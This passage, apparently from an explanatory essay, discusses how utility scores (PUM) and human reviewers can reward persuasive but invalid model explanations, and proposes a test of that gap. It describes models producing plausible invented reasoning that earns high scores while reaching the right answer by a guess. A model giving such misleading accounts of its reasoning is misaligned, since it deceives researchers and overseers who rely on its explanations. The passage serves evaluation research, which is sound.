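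Human judgement has a similar weakness. Pal and colleagues asked 15 computer science and healthcare researchers to rate explanations of medical calculations. The ratings tracked more closely with how consistently an explanation led models to the same answer than with how often that answer was right. The study covered only four ways of producing explanations, so the comparison is tentative. If it holds more widely, human reviewers may not catch the persuasive errors that a utility score misses.

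The sceptics have the stronger argument where validity matters as much as the answer. Chan and colleagues argue that a model that invents a plausible biological pathway and guesses the right result is "arguably more dangerous than one that is transparently wrong", because it can lead researchers to run useless experiments. A low utility score can still indicate that a solution is misleading or too compressed for weaker readers, but a high score shouldn't count as evidence of validity or honesty, which need separate checks. Researchers could measure the gap between utility and validity by inserting invalid steps that leave the final answer unchanged, then comparing how far scores fall for PUM and for a PRM trained on human step labels.
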